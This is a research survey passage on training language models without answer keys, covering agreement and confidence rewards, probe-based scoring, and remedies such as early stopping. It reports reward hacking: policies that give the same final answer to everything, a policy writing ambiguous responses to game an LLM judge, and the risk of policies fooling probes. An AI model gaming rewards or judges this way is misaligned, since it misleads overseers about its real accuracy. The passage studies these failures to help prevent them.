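With an entropy cutoff of 0.5, a trainer would have labelled this question "I don't know" before training, but would now keep Lisbon as the target. If Lisbon had been right, the reward and the entropy would have changed in the same way, but the share of right samples would have risen from 70% to 100%. The entropy is now zero whether Lisbon is right or wrong. Training on agreement can therefore make agreement useless as a signal for abstention, even when it makes the model more accurate on average.

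*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, under this kind of reward, the probability of the model's most likely answer approaches 1 whether or not that answer is correct. Accuracy can still improve at first, because the most common answer is often more likely to be correct than a single sample. But a policy can also earn the maximum reward by giving the same answer to every question.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) observed both the early improvement and this collapse in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems, using the majority vote among 32 solutions to each problem in place of an answer key. The model's accuracy on three unfamiliar competition sets peaked at about twice its level before training. With two of the three training sets, it roughly matched a model trained with the key.

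On the third set, DAPO (17,398 problems), accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the accuracy that training with the answer key eventually reached. It then collapsed, just as the rate of agreement jumped. By the end, the model was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Accuracy collapsed in a similar way on one of the other sets when training continued past two passes through it.

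*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 training steps. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution of a given strength, the model correctly calculates that it needs 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gives 0 as its final answer. It does the same on a problem about a spinning wheel, and receives the full reward both times because all its attempts end in 0. The model can still solve these problems, but its final answers no longer show this. A trainer who relied on agreement among its final answers would conclude that the model was certain of the answer 0.

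The failure can also be milder. *From the Inside Out* (2026) reports that when Qwen2.5-7B was trained on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, agreement quickly reached its maximum, while accuracy levelled off at around step 125.

### Rewarding confidence directly

A trainer can reward a model's confidence without comparing its answers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, tested three such rewards. One of them, self-certainty, is higher the further the model's next-token probabilities are from being evenly spread. The other two reward low entropy at each token and high probability for the whole response. All three push the policy towards more predictable text. These are accuracies on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, after training with self-certainty:

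| Model | Start | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 60 | Step 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4% | 58.3% | 52.6% | 49.6% | 45.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6% | 62.1% | 59.1% | 53.4% | 49.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.7% | 62.1% | 57.1% | 56.3% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 57.1% | 52.2% | 51.8% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math | 53.2% | 63.0% | 64.6% | 65.6% | 67.0% |

Four of the five models ended below where they started. The exception had already been trained extensively on mathematics, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this knowledge protected it. The results also depended on the reward. When rewarded for low entropy at each token, Qwen3-4B rose from 59.1% to 79.8% at step 60 and was still at 78.8% at step 80.

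For Qwen2.5-3B, the early gain came from better formatting. The number of responses that were right and in the required format rose from 260 to 288 by step 20. The number that were right in any format went from 291 to 289 over the same steps, then fell to 261 by step 40. (The paper prints 235 for the last figure, apparently because two totals were swapped.) An early rise in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a confidence reward improves a model's reasoning.

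Training also removed many of the words that signal doubt or a change of direction, such as "wait", "maybe" and "however". In Qwen3-1.7B, these words fell from 5.4% to 3.4% of the text. Some of this loss is useful. On one algebra problem, the original model found the right answer, −13*x* + 3, but kept checking it until it ran out of space. After 40 steps with the token-entropy reward, it gave the right answer and stopped. After 80, it added up the terms incorrectly and answered −5*x* + 3 without checking. A model that learns to stop checking its work may also become less likely to say "I don't know", though these experiments did not test abstention.

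Most of this evidence comes from Qwen models on mathematics. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) says the question of when training without labels works is unsettled, and that some reported gains may come from test problems already in the models' training data. KnowRL, which rewards agreement among a model's judgements of what it can do, has the same basic weakness as majority voting, but its runs were too different for these step counts to predict when it would fail.

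### Probes after the policy has trained on them

Choosing outputs by a probe's score also selects for the probe's mistakes. Suppose a model writes 32 corrections of a false claim, all of them bad, and the probe has a 5% chance of giving any bad correction a high score. If the probe's mistakes are independent, there is an 81% chance that at least one of the 32 gets a high score, and the system will then choose a high-scoring bad correction. Reinforcement learning repeats this selection at every step and makes the chosen outputs more likely. A model may therefore learn to get high scores from a probe without learning the behaviour the probe is meant to detect.

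KARL's developers ran into a related problem when they used a language model to judge whether each response was right, wrong or an abstention. The policy learned to write ambiguous responses, which the judge could count as right if they happened to contain the answer and as abstentions if they didn't. The developers fixed this by first searching each response for phrases such as "I don't know" and sending only the responses without them to the judge.

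Prasad and colleagues tested whether their reward probes still worked after 360 training steps. They had the policy write 32 responses to each flagged claim and used the probes to pick the best. In one version, the probes read the frozen original model's hidden states, as they had during training. In the other, they read the trained policy's own hidden states. Gemini then judged how often the chosen response corrected the false claim or properly retracted it, and the rates were almost identical for the two versions.

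A developer can therefore run the probes on the trained policy without keeping a second copy of the model in memory. The result is also some evidence that training didn't change the hidden states in ways that matter to these probes. But the test used a single training run, and the reward depended only on the policy's text, so training didn't directly reward changes to its hidden states. The result therefore doesn't show what would happen if the probes read the policy's own states during training.

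Comparing two sets of hidden states also doesn't show whether the policy had learned to write text that misleads the probes whichever model reads it. Gemini's grades are better evidence on this. The share of flagged false claims that the policy corrected or retracted rose during training, so the probes were still rewarding real improvements. Prasad and colleagues conclude that, in this case, learning the behaviour was easier for the policy than evading the probes, but they warn that further optimisation might change this.

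### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it helps with | What remains | New external labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen scoring model | The policy can't change how its outputs are scored | The scorer's existing mistakes | None |
| Refreshed labels | Labels follow what the policy can now answer | Repeated errors, if the labels come from agreement | Many, if they come from an answer key |
| Retrained probe | The probe learns from the policy's recent outputs | Mistakes in the new labels | A new batch each time |
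| Occasional answer-key checks | The trainer can see when the signal fails | The failure itself | A few hundred |
| Early stopping | Training ends before accuracy collapses | Any damage already done | A small validation set |

A frozen model can be used throughout training to judge whether claims are true, because their truth doesn't depend on the policy. Abstention training needs fresh labels because the questions the policy can answer correctly change during training, and a frozen copy can only estimate which ones the original model could answer. But labels based on the policy's agreement with itself may reinforce its errors. KARL avoids this by using an answer key.

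Several methods are designed to make agreement harder to exploit. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also uses rephrased versions of each question. Its voting accuracy stayed stable in three Qwen models, whereas accuracy under ordinary majority voting fell sharply. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes other versions that use a teacher that changes more slowly than the policy, or that filter out uncertain majority answers. According to the survey, the reward still depends on the model's own answers. A model that answers that the singer was born in Lisbon will probably give the same answer to a rephrased question.

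Retraining the probe is the least tested remedy. The closest example is IPoET, which refits its estimator on newly marked answers between rounds of policy training, but it ran only two rounds. Retraining the probe in a system like Prasad and colleagues' would mean paying for Gemini to grade more of the policy's corrections. Prasad and colleagues suggest a cheaper option, which is to use an expensive checker only when the probe's confidence is low. This would help with borderline cases but would miss outputs that the probe wrongly scores with high confidence, which are the ones that selection favours. A trainer should therefore also send the checker a random sample of high-scoring outputs.

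Early stopping is the best-supported safeguard for training with agreement rewards. Shafayat and colleagues report that a small validation set with known answers can reliably identify the peak in accuracy. The trainer can't choose the stopping point in advance, because accuracy peaked at around 20 steps for some models in *No Free Lunch* and after at least 400 steps on DAPO. A sudden jump in agreement, or in how far the policy has moved from the original model, is a useful warning that needs no labels, but watching for jumps could miss a gradual decline like the one in Qwen2.5-3B. A small penalty for moving away from the original model isn't enough, since both studies used one and accuracy still fell.

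A small answer-key check can catch a serious failure. With 200 marked questions, the margin of error on accuracy is about 7 percentage points either way, which is small enough to notice a model that has started answering 0 to everything but too large to notice one that is slowly getting worse. The trainer should also measure the AUROC of the signal on the same questions, because accuracy can hold steady while agreement stops distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. If that happens, stopping training and returning to an earlier version of the model is usually safer than moving the abstention cutoff, since no cutoff can separate answers that all have the same score.
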